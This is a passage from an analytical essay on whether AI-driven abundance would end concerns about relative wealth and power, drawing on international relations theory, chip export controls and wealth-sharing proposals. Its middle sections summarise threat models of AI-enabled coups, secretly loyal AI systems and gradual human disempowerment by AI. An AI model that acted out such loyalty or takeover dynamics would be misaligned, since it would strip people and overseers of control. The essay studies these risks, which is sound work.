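Scholars of international relations have long argued about whether states care more about their own gains or about how those gains compare with others'. Liberal theorists held that states cooperate when each expects to benefit. The political scientist Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that this is not enough. No world government protects states from one another, so today's trading partner may use its gains as tomorrow's enemy. Grieco expressed a state's satisfaction with a deal as

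*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much the state minds its partner gaining more. Suppose sharing AI would raise two countries' incomes from 1 and 10 to 100 and 10,000. Their gains would be 99 and 9,990, so even a slight concern about the gap (*k* above about 0.01) would lead the poorer country to turn down a hundredfold increase in income.

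Abundance alone doesn't change that decision. If both gains were multiplied by a thousand, *U* would also be multiplied by a thousand, but its sign would stay the same. Abundance would make cooperation easier only if it also lowered *k*, for instance because the poorer country was sure that nobody could use the extra wealth against it.

Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that such worries matter much less when there are many states. Suppose a deal gives one state 3 and its partner 5, and *k* is 2. If these are the only two states, *U* is −1 and the first state refuses. If there are also nine states that gain nothing, and *W* is the average gain of all ten others, then *W* is 0.5 and *U* is 8. The first state now accepts, because it gets ahead of the nine other states even though it falls behind its partner.

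Snidal's argument is reassuring for trade among the 193 countries on Leicht's list, but less so for the United States and China, whose rivalry in advanced AI is much closer to the two-state case.

### The chip rules of November 2026

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent these chips in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or with a parent company there. The rule also covers companies with the same ties to Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold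 for significant computing power is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is small for a modern data centre.

This looks like a state giving up an absolute gain to limit a rival's. American companies lose sales, and Chinese companies get less computing power. If a sale is worth 1 to the United States and 5 to China, then under Grieco's formula the United States should block it whenever *k* is above 0.25. But a government that cared only about its own absolute safety might also block the sale if it expected China to use the chips for weapons. BIS (2026), the US agency that issued the rule, says it wants to keep others from exploiting sensitive technology in ways that threaten national security, which fits either explanation.

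The rule also affects countries outside the rivalry. It adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian data centre operator may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one. This supports Trajano and Luyt's point that access depends on who controls the chips.

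Such controls would not necessarily end once chips were plentiful, because the stated reason for them is security rather than a shortage, and a larger supply would not make China less of a rival.

### Gaps during the transition

Even if gaps in access to AI did not matter in the end, they could matter before then. Once the leading country reached technological maturity, a country six months behind would catch up six months later. But if growth were fast, a lot could happen in those six months. The table shows how much richer a leader would be than an otherwise identical follower at different growth rates.

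| Growth of both economies | Lead of two months | Lead of six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | 0.3 percent richer | 1 percent richer |
| 18 percent a year | 2.8 percent richer | 8.6 percent richer |
| Doubling every year | 12 percent richer | 41 percent richer |
| Doubling every month | 4 times as rich | 64 times as rich |

The delay Imas finds reassuring is therefore harmless at today's growth rates, but it would leave the follower enormously far behind at the fastest rate Hanson has suggested. The follower would catch up once growth slowed, provided it could keep copying.

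Coefficient Giving considers the objection that an income gap would be "just a blip" before a rich future for everyone. It answers that this is true only if poor countries later grow faster than the leaders. If everyone grows at the same rate, the gap stays. If AI's boost to growth fades, poor countries do catch up, but billions of people will have spent years with far lower incomes than they could have had, and some will have died of diseases that the leaders could already cure.

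The leader might also use a lead of a few months to stop others from catching up, which could let it set the terms for everyone else. It could buy up land or other resources in fixed supply, or refuse to sell the chips that followers need. Trammell and Patel warn that the country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined. Other countries could then no longer pressure it with sanctions, because it could threaten them economically or militarily.

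## How control of a superintelligent system gives power over other people

The remaining premise of the argument from abundance is that having more than other people gives nobody power over them. If that is false, a few people could decide how everyone else lives, even if everyone lives in luxury.

### Purchasing power and power over people

Everyone's purchasing power can grow at once, as when one person's income rises from 1 to 100 and another's from 10 to 10,000. Power over other people is the ability to decide what happens to them, whether or not they agree. When two people disagree about a decision that affects them both, only one can have the final say, however rich they both become.

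Voting in a company shows the difference between wealth and power. Suppose one shareholder owns 51 percent of the shares, another owns 49 percent, and a simple majority settles everything. The smaller shareholder gets almost half of the profits but can never win a vote against the larger one, even if the company grows a thousandfold and makes them a thousand times richer. Now suppose three people own 49, 49 and 2 percent. Any two of them can outvote the third, so the person with 2 percent of the profits has as much voting power as either of the others.

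Some kinds of power don't depend on having more than other people. Two neighbours can each have the final say over their own garden, though they can't both have it over the fence between them. In the same way, a society can give everyone control over their own life, even though it can't rank everyone first. Premise 5 could be true in such a society, but only if no amount of wealth let one person take that control from another.

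The sociologist Anthony Giddens made a similar distinction between allocative resources, which give people control over things, and authoritative resources, which give them control over other people. Sharma, Kumar and Jakhar (2024), in *The End of History?*, argue that superintelligence could be the ultimate authoritative resource. It might work out what to produce and how, but whoever controlled it would decide who got the results. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what people want would not change this. In the "enslaved god" scenario, which they take from the physicist Max Tegmark, people fully control a superintelligence and may destroy themselves by using it against one another.

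Owning something does not guarantee control of it either. In 1941 the political theorist James Burnham argued that managers were replacing capitalists as the ruling class. He expected any remaining capitalists to play golf in Florida while managers made every important decision, as Milanović and Gilman (2026) recount in *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale*. Capitalism survived despite his forecast, but his example illustrates how people could have plenty of purchasing power and no say in important decisions.

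### A generous owner who can stop at any time

Suppose one person owns the only superintelligent system and everything it produces. Giving everyone else a luxurious life takes 5 percent of the output, which the owner gladly provides. The owner has never threatened anyone, but no law or rival could stop the owner from ending this support tomorrow, so the recipients have no assurance that it will continue.

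The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that people subject to such power lack freedom. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their lives at will. A slave with a kind master may go years without an order or a beating, but the master could still impose either at any time. Pettit calls this power domination and freedom from it non-domination. On the rival view that freedom is simply the absence of interference, the slave is free as long as the master does not interfere.

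Pettit's view explains why the form of the payments matters. In a second world, the payments could be exactly the same, but recipients could go to court if the money stopped, and the owner could change neither the law nor the judges. People could buy the same things in both worlds. But in the first, someone who had drawn a cruel cartoon of the owner would have to consider how the owner might react before publishing it. The owner's power would be enough to make the cartoonist careful, even without censorship.

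Other philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the owner were certain never to stop, whatever anyone drew, the recipients would lose little or nothing. That is a reasonable objection to Pettit's theory, but it gives limited comfort here, because small risks add up. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that the owner or an heir ends the payments, the chance that they last a century is

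0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 37 percent

For people who expected to live for 1,000 years, a risk of only 0.1 percent a year would lead to about the same result.

The owner's power also depends much more on what the recipients would lose than on what the owner spends. If wage talks fail at a bakery, the bakers lose their pay and the bakery loses its bread. But if the owner of the system stops paying, the recipients lose everything, while the owner's income rises from 95 to 100 percent of output. This makes a threat to stop paying easy to believe, and the owner never has to carry it out if people give in.

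The arrangement is still no worse than poverty, and a family without clean water would be right to accept the owner's money. The weak claim is true in this example, but premise 5 is false, so the strong claim fails.

### People whose work nobody needs

One person owning everything is an extreme case, but people could lose their bargaining power under ordinary governments and firms. The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, warns of this. We can put the argument as three premises:

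1. Governments and firms treat people well partly because they need their work, taxes or military service.
2. Full automation ends that need.
3. Nothing else gives people comparable bargaining power.

If all three are true, rulers and owners lose a large part of their reason to treat people well.

Drago and Laine suggest three causes for states' growing concern for their people over the past few centuries: liberal ideas, enough wealth to help the poor, and the advantage a state gains from free, prosperous and educated citizens. They expect AI to increase wealth greatly and to affect ideas in complicated ways, but to remove the advantage of having such citizens. People with nothing to offer the butcher would then have to rely on his kindness for their dinner, rather than on his self-interest as Adam Smith could.

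The first premise has historical support. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. A government that needs skilled workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders.

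Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, mentions that the samurai, some of the world's most skilled swordsmen, lost their place in Japanese society once conscripted peasants with modern rifles could beat them. The example also shows that new weapons can spread power, since an army of riflemen depends on far more people than an army of samurai. An army of machines would depend on far fewer people, which could concentrate power instead.

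Carvalho also imagines that a few AI companies might one day stop a country by cutting off software it can't do without, much as workers can by going on strike. He expects economic elites to have no reason to support a universal basic income once they no longer depend on workers. He presents all this as a tail risk, a catastrophe that may well not happen, and says the companies' power would depend on how hard it was for others to catch up with them.

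Selectorate theory gives a more exact account of how bargaining power affects policy. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Leaders need the support of a winning coalition to stay in office. This coalition might be a few generals in a dictatorship, or perhaps half of the voters in a democracy. Leaders can reward it with private payments or with public goods that benefit everybody.

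Suppose a leader who depends on a coalition of supporters can spend 500 either on cash for its members or on a road worth 2 to each person. If the coalition has 10 members, each would get 50 in cash, so the leader hands out the cash. If it has 1,000 members, each would get only 0.5, so the leader builds the road. The road becomes the better choice once the coalition passes 250 members. If machines replace soldiers and officials, a coalition that was above 250 may fall below it, and the leader will then stop building roads even if the leader's motives haven't changed.

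The theory also suggests that the argument is weakest for democracies, because people who lose their jobs to automation can still vote. Democratic leaders should therefore keep building roads for as long as elections decide who holds office.

### Evidence from oil-rich states

Governments that get most of their money from oil are the closest present-day example of rulers who don't need their people's work. A small workforce can produce the oil, and the revenue means the government doesn't have to tax everyone else. Political scientists call countries that depend on such income from abroad rentier states, and some have reversed an old slogan to "no representation without taxation" to sum up their politics.

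*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) finds strong evidence that oil helps dictatorships last. Of 114 countries that were authoritarian in 1960 or when they later became independent, none with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combines 246 estimates from 29 studies and also finds that oil tends to go with less democracy, though the link varies a lot by region and by countries' institutions.

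Falling oil production seems to have the opposite effect. *Declining oil production leads to more democratic governments* studies 36 countries that passed peak oil output. Their democracy scores were flat in the ten years before the peak and rose in the 20 years after. This fits the first premise of the bargaining argument well, since a government with less oil money presumably has to rely more on its people.

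Several researchers dispute the claim that oil wealth hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and civil rights. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) reports a similar conclusion by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think that any such harm is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may recently have helped some democracies to last. They point out that Mexico and Indonesia became democratic while producing a lot of oil.

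The kind of government a country has when the money arrives may matter most. Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil Discoveries and Democracy* compared each of 12 countries where oil discoveries peaked after 1970 with a weighted average of similar countries that had made no such discoveries. In the published version, the countries with oil ended up on average 8 percent less democratic than the comparison predicted. But India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic, showed no significant change.

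Norway was already a democracy when it found oil. Qatar's citizens are among the richest in the world, but they can't vote out their emir, so a windfall can end poverty whether or not people control those who distribute it. Drago and Laine's best case for an automated world is a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but people without capital can no longer change much.

The comparison with oil could understate or overstate AI's effect. Oil states still need human soldiers, police officers and doctors, so full automation would remove more of people's bargaining power than oil has. But many oil states were poor and undemocratic when their oil money arrived, while much of the wealth from AI may go to rich democracies with long-established courts and elections. Ross adds that researchers still don't agree on how oil helps dictators stay in power. If the main reason is that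 oil pays for larger police forces, for example, the evidence from oil states is less relevant to what happens when governments stop needing taxpayers.

### A lead that nobody can challenge

People could lose bargaining power in a world with many governments and firms, but a decisive strategic advantage would put one party in charge of everyone. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that if AI speeds up its own development enough, a project only months ahead could become far more capable than its rivals before they catch up. The project's leaders could then dominate the world if they could turn that lead into weapons, cyberattacks or economic pressure that nobody could resist, and were willing to use them.

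A lead of a few months matters far more when growth is fast, as with the income gap between a leading country and a follower. Bostrom therefore thought a very fast transition would probably leave one project in charge, and a slow one would probably leave several.

The nearest historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The United States did not use those four years to take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and many Americans would have been horrified by the idea. So a large lead in one technology does not necessarily lead to domination. But a superintelligence could provide many new technologies at once, including ways to overcome the practical obstacles that American leaders faced.

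Weaker countries can also protect themselves without catching up. A country with a few hidden submarines and enough nuclear missiles can deter an attacker a hundred times richer, because the attacker would still lose its cities. Deterrence requires a certain amount of force rather than a certain share of the world's total, so in principle both sides can have enough. A lead in AI becomes decisive if it lets the stronger side find the submarines or shoot down the missiles. Relative position would then matter enormously, even between countries that had all the goods they wanted.

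If the winner practised epsilon-magnanimity, everyone else would be in the position of the generous owner's dependants.

### A small group that seizes power

A leader who wants to seize a country may need an advantage only over its own citizens. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how this could happen. Until now, anyone trying to take over a state has needed many people to go along with it. If a few people control AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists, they may no longer need anyone else's help.

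A simple calculation shows how much protection the need for helpers could provide. Suppose a plot fails if any participant refuses to take part or reveals it, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so. A plot by ten people then has about a 90 percent chance of holding together. A plot that needs 1,000 people has

0.99<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.004 percent

or about one chance in 23,000. Real plotters do better than this, because soldiers often wait to see which side is winning and then join it. But refusals have stopped coups. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, and their attempt collapsed after special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

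Davidson and his co-authors identify three situations that would make such a seizure easier. A head of state might replace officers with AI systems that obey only that person. Someone at an AI company might secretly train systems to be loyal to them, and armies and ministries might then buy those systems. A few people might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. None of these situations requires the public to be poor, and a new ruler could raise everybody's income to win support.

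Leaders may present exclusive access as a safety measure. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology leaders of promoting a story in which godlike AI is inevitable and only they can protect humanity from it. Restricting access to a dangerous system may be sensible, but it leaves fewer people able to stop those who have access.

Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI would make coups easier overall. They expect fewer people to control an AI army, which would help a plotter inside the chain of command. But code could also restrict what each commander may order, whereas today's armies rely on custom and loyalty. Those restrictions would hinder a plotter outside the chain of command. The outcome would depend on who wrote the restrictions and who could change them.

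### Owners who lose control too

In all these cases, some people gain the power that others lose. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which people in general lose power, including the owners of AI. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well because they depend on human work, thought and co-operation. That dependence disappears as AI replaces people in these systems. People who try to keep humans in charge fall behind competitors who don't, and those competitors can use their economic power to change laws and opinions. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, even though nobody planned this and each AI system may be following its instructions.

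The competitive pressure on owners to give up control depends on how much keeping it would slow their growth. Suppose two companies start out equally large. One is run entirely by AI and grows by 20 percent a year, while the other has human directors who review every major decision and grows by 18 percent. After 50 years, the first company is about 2.3 times as large as the second, which has lost some influence but hasn't been ruined. If human review cut growth to 10 percent, the first company would be about 78 times as large, and the second company's directors would have little effect on the economy as a whole.

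Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep substantial wealth and may live very well, but AI systems control a growing share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, though entertainment might still be nearly free. The paper compares people in this situation to farm cattle, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

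Relative disempowerment would be compatible with the weak claim, because nobody would have to be poor. The paper draws a cultural parallel with many Indigenous peoples of North America, who have better tools for making and sharing their art than ever before, and whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant, but who have little influence in the countries where they live.

The writer Fernando Borretti argued in 2026 that amassing capital would not protect people from such a future. The LessWrong post *against the permanent underclass* goes through a list of possible futures and likewise argues that getting rich in time is not a reliable defence in any of them. Shares are useful only if someone enforces the owner's rights, and the enforcers may not need shareholders any more than they need workers.

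If this is right, relative position among humans would eventually matter much less, because neither a billionaire nor a pensioner would have any say. The strong claim's conclusion would then be partly true, but because people had lost their power over one another to machines, not because of abundance.

The evidence for gradual disempowerment is mostly indirect, since people still do most of the work in every economy and consumers do most of the spending. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a ban or a popular revolt could interrupt it. This is a good reason to doubt that the process will happen on schedule, but defenders of the strong claim can't use it, because their claim already assumes that superintelligence arrives.

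### Whether generosity gets cheaper

One objection is that the owner would gain little by withholding what growth has made cheap, which is the reasoning behind epsilon-magnanimity. The same reasoning applies to the leader choosing between cash and a road. With a budget of 1,000,000 and a coalition of ten, each member could receive 100,000 in cash. Building the road would reduce each share by only 50, so even a little goodwill would be enough to get it built.

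This objection removes most of the reason to fear poverty. Drago and Laine themselves accept part of it, noting that most pre-industrial societies would have gone bankrupt if they had tried to do much for the poor. The objection fails if the owner has no goodwill at all, or wants the land and energy that the recipients need to survive.

Even if abundance makes it easy for the owner of a superintelligent system to give everyone luxuries, the owner may still have reason to deny them independence, so the fear of domination remains. Suppose the owner controls output worth 1,000, and luxuries for everyone cost 50. Letting people organise and vote gives them a 1 percent chance of removing the owner, who would then lose everything, so the owner's expected loss is about 10. If output rises to 1,000,000, the luxuries still cost 50, but the expected loss rises to about 10,000. A selfish owner would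 at first give up less by allowing this freedom than by providing the luxuries, but would later give up 200 times as much. The expected loss would be much smaller for an owner who could count on a comfortable retirement and wanted nothing more.

Sharing the wealth can even add to the owner's power. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if governments tax AI companies and hand out the money, people will depend on the state while the state no longer depends on their taxes. The payments would keep people out of poverty but also give officials a way to pressure them.

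### Whether law and democracy would last

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that law, democracy and rival centres of power would persist. If he is right, his objection answers the fear of domination as well as the fear of poverty. An owner who had to obey courts and elected governments couldn't stop the payments at will, so the recipients would have the protection that Pettit thinks freedom requires.

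Pensioners are a good example of how this could work. Most do no paid work and none serve in the army, but politicians in many democracies compete hard for their votes. People can evidently keep political power for decades after employers stop needing them. The results for India and Colombia also suggest that an established democracy can survive a windfall that makes its government less dependent on taxpayers.

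However, pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves and would object if a government stopped counting their parents' votes. In a fully automated society, the government would not need human workers or soldiers, so courts and elections would have to survive without their help, and no country has tried this.

The law would also have to be enforceable against the owners of the strongest AI. A court order has little effect if the police have weaker AI systems than the person they want to arrest, or if their systems secretly obey that person. Krier's objection is therefore strongest if democracies keep control of their security forces throughout the transition. Davidson and his co-authors think a seizure of power is most likely to succeed during that period.

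### Whether competing systems would limit each other

If several parties own systems of similar strength, none of them would have a decisive strategic advantage that let it impose its will on the others. Anyone planning a coup would face opponents with capable AI of their own. Even a party with few resources may matter if the larger ones need its support, as with the three shareholders.

Dividing control among several owners is a good answer to the fear that one person will dominate everyone, but it protects people who own no system only if they can move from one owner to another. Suppose ten owners each support a tenth of the population. A threat from one of them is much less frightening if people can easily move to another. Bakeries compete for shoppers because shoppers bring money, but owners who need neither workers nor customers have no such reason to compete for people to support, and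 might prefer that somebody else support them. They would be more willing to accept people with votes or property of their own.

Competition could also make gradual disempowerment worse. An owner without rivals can let people make decisions slowly, but an owner with several rivals may fall behind by doing so. Although having many competing systems makes it less likely that one person will end up ruling everybody, it therefore makes it more likely that machines will end up making the decisions. The rivals could avoid this by agreeing to keep people in charge, if each could check that the others were keeping the agreement.

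## Sharing income compared with sharing control

A government could satisfy premise 4, that everyone gets enough, by sending people money. Premise 5, that having more gives nobody power over those with less, also depends on who decides what the machines do. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals for sharing wealth by how much control over capital they give ordinary citizens. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI and robots that can do people's work.

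### Three ways to pay everyone the same amount

Suppose one company owns every machine in a country and pays out an annual profit of 100 per citizen. The government wants each citizen to get 50, and could arrange this in three ways:

- *Universal basic income:* private shareholders own the company, and the government taxes away half the profit and pays it out in cash.
- *Sovereign wealth fund:* the government owns half the shares and pays out the dividends.
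- *Universal basic capital:* the government divides half the shares equally among citizens, and the company pays them dividends directly.

In the first year, everyone has the same amount to spend under all three.

Under a basic income, private shareholders keep all the votes in the company. Citizens can influence it only by electing politicians who tax and regulate it. A new parliament could cut the payment, or the company could move its machines to a country with lower taxes. Recipients have no stake to sell, but they could borrow against future payments and spend the money immediately. Trammell and Ho suggest that governments might restrict such borrowing, as the United States does with Social Security.

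With a wealth fund, the government casts half the votes and collects dividends wherever the company moves. Citizens again have nothing to sell, but they depend on the government to pass the money on. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's pays for public services, and a government could switch between these policies. Control could also become more concentrated, because a single minister might cast half the votes in the company that makes everything.

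Basic capital gives citizens shares, so they vote and receive dividends without going through the state. A government that wanted to stop the dividends would have to tax or seize property, which is harder to do quietly than reducing a benefit. But citizens can sell their shares. If 2 percent of the remaining holders sold each year, only about 36 percent would still have shares after 50 years, and the rest would have lost both the income and the vote. Something similar happened in Russia in the early 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and a few people ended up owning much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from using their shares to raise money in an emergency.

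The government could instead pay cash and let people buy shares if they wanted them. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons against this. People used to living on wages might save too little, a large fund might invest more cheaply than millions of individuals, and concentrated ownership might harm people who had no part in the sale. The last reason matters most for premise 5. Someone who sells one share in ten million gives up almost no influence, but if everyone sells, the buyers control the company.

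### Payments that depend on goodwill

All these payments could stop if the people in charge no longer needed citizens' work. Trammell and Ho think this view may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many people who do no paid work. In their account, a rich person who cheats on taxes faces a legal system that the other taxpayers fund, so each rich person has a reason to keep paying. This arrangement could outlast the need for workers, but the rich could also renegotiate it among themselves.

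At the other extreme, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen some machines and a switch that can turn them off. The owner described earlier spends 5 percent of output on supporting everyone else and loses nothing by stopping. If 1,000 recipients could each switch off a thousandth of the machines, ending support for 300 recipients would save the owner 1.5 percent of output but risk the loss of 30 percent. The switches would give people the kind of bargaining power that workers now have when they strike. They would also give blackmailers and hackers a way to shut down essential machinery, and Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the risks could be immense.

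### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI firms sign a binding contract, before they become enormously rich, to give away part of their profits if these reach an extreme level, such as 1 percent of world output. At today's level of output, that is more than $1 trillion a year. A separate organisation, also a party to the contract, would receive the money and distribute it for the common good.

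In the $6 quadrillion economy that could pay everyone $40,000, 1 percent of output is $60 trillion. Suppose a firm earned $600 trillion a year and gave away half of everything above $60 trillion. It would pay out $270 trillion a year, or about $32,500 for each of the world's 8.3 billion people. One firm could therefore almost end poverty, while its owners kept $330 trillion a year and all their votes.

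The proposal has to be cheap for firms when they sign, because directors must act in their company's interests. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing is legal in the United States because a windfall is unlikely and the promise earns goodwill from employees, customers and governments. A 1 percent chance of one day owing $100 billion has an expected cost of $1 billion. If the chance rises to 50 percent, the expected cost is $50 billion, which directors will find much harder to justify. Firms therefore need to sign well before a windfall looks likely.

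Critics object that investors would prefer firms that had not signed, putting signatories at a disadvantage. A signatory could reassure new investors by exempting their shares from the clause, but if the firm kept raising money this way, the clause would eventually cover very little of its profit. The contract would also work only if courts could enforce it against a firm earning a tenth of the world's output.

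### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) describes a model that would instead spread ownership of AI companies. Companies would develop AGI under ordinary corporate law and government safety rules, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold it with great conviction.

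He prefers it partly because property law is well tested, unlike a new institution designed for AGI. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a reason to protect the companies from seizure. Rival governments could share in a project's success, which might make them a little less eager to race against it. As a last resort, a foreign government could seize data centres on its territory, or several governments together could use a remote switch to disable the hardware.

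Owning shares need not bring much power, however. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, shares come in three classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company issued 900, 90 and 10 shares of these classes, all with the same claim on profits, holders of the 1,000-vote shares would get 1 percent of the profits and about 85 percent of the votes. Holders of the one-vote shares would get 90 percent of the profits and less than 8 percent of the votes. Even shareholders with full voting rights may leave decisions to fund managers. Bostrom cites a finding that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. The same could happen under universal basic capital if citizens held their shares through such funds.

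The main criticism is that poor people can't afford shares. Bostrom agrees that this is unfair but asks what the realistic alternative is. He estimates that the Gini coefficient of share ownership worldwide is between 0.90 and 0.92. If the United States nationalised AGI development and gave every American an equal stake, the coefficient would be 0.96, because about 96 percent of the world's people would have no stake. He adds that governments and charities could buy shares for the poor. His reply is persuasive for people in Brazil or Malawi, but less so for the poorer half of Americans, who own 1 percent of publicly traded shares and would gain much more from an equal national stake.

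Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 shows how little an open sale of shares does to equalise wealth. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the company's roughly 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion at the end of the first day's trading, an average of about $82 million each. The poorest third of American households, about 45 million of them, had a combined net worth of $432 billion, or about $9,600 per household. Anyone with a brokerage account could buy the shares, but a household with $9,600, perhaps mostly in the value of a car, could not buy many.

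Bostrom recognises that wide ownership may add little to living standards if AI brings astronomical wealth. If one investor ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 percent, everyone alive could have about ten solar systems. But he adds that such wealth may never come, and that many people also have desires about rank that no amount of resources can satisfy. Voting shares would also give people a peaceful way to help run the company. He intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, so it does not settle who would have power afterwards.

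Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* instead proposes that countries share control through a single project with a monopoly on AGI development. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, through which many countries jointly ran communications satellites. One aim is to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Bostrom thinks his own model would be more practical, especially if AGI is close, because companies and stock markets already exist.

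### Giving people AI instead of money

Governments could also try to spread power by widening access to AI. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) contrasts a world run by one supposedly perfect system with a messier one in which billions of people use many competing models. He expects the messier world to be freer and more resilient, because plural societies have done better in the past.

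Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, would prefer to pause AI development, but considers how people might keep their freedom if it continues. He thinks civil liberties would survive superintelligence only if those who controlled it allowed them. One possible safeguard is a gradual process that gives everyone an AI to protect their own interests. Putting a democratic government in charge of AI would instead leave citizens dependent on that government. Dickens sees two problems with spreading AI widely: liberal rights protect only those whom a liberal society includes, and competition between many AI systems could make a catastrophe more likely.

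How much power a personal AI gives its user depends on who can take it away. If it runs in a company's data centre, the company can change it or cut off access, much as a government can cut a basic income. Someone who owns the computer it runs on is more secure, but can give up that security by selling the computer. They also can't run as much AI as a neighbour who owns 1,000 such computers.

### Schemes in 2026

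The United States has adopted a small version of universal basic capital, though it was not designed for superintelligence. The government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born between 2025 and 2028 (Revell, 2026, *Trump Accounts explained*). In November, SpaceX promised one of its shares to every active account, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised to match the gift (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*). Musk's pledge was reported to be worth $18 billion (Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*).

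$18 billion divided among roughly 72 million American children is about $250 each. A newborn with $1,250 in total could draw $50 a year at a 4 percent return. To pay $40,000 a year, the account must grow to $1 million, which would take about 137 years at 5 percent growth and 37 years at 20 percent. The accounts could provide a good living only if they grew extremely fast or the government contributed far more.

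Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger sovereign wealth fund. He wants the public to own half of the major AI companies, according to *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'* (Hale, 2026). *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) puts the fund in his bill at $7 trillion. At a 4 percent return, it would pay each American about $820 a year, so it would have to grow roughly fiftyfold to pay $40,000.

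President Trump has also shown interest in public ownership, telling reporters in June that making Americans partners in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Stan (2026) writes in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM but had no legal mechanism for giving the public shares in AI companies.

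In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described talks about a smaller holding. At a valuation of $850 billion, 5 percent of OpenAI would be worth about $125 per American, and the other shareholders could always outvote the government. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026), by a British member of parliament, calls for a National AI Dividend Fund in Britain.

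Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that Sanders's fund would give the government major control over AI companies and a motive never to let them fail. A government that profits from a company may also regulate it less strictly. Zuckerman suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may want a state investor as insurance against regulation. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the civic benefits of public ownership. If the fund held only non-voting shares, the government would gain less control, but it would still have a financial motive to regulate the companies leniently, and citizens would lose the influence that makes a fund better than a basic income.

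### Whether voters would accept inequality

If voters kept their power, they might not leave the choice of scheme to the owners. frmsaul (2026), in *Inequality &lt;&gt; Democracy &lt;&gt; ASI*, argues that a society can keep only two of the three things in the title, where ASI means artificial superintelligence. The argument, published in November, has three steps:

1. Voters in democracies dislike inequality but tolerate it because they believe that the policies behind it, such as low taxes on investment gains and inheritances, bring growth.
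2. Once AI does all the work and decides where to invest, inequality no longer brings growth.
3. Voters notice this and vote against inequality.

Step 2 needs a qualification. Taxing owners who save, like the thrifty family, would still slow growth if the government spent the money. But a public fund could reinvest just as much, so growth would require saving but not private fortunes.

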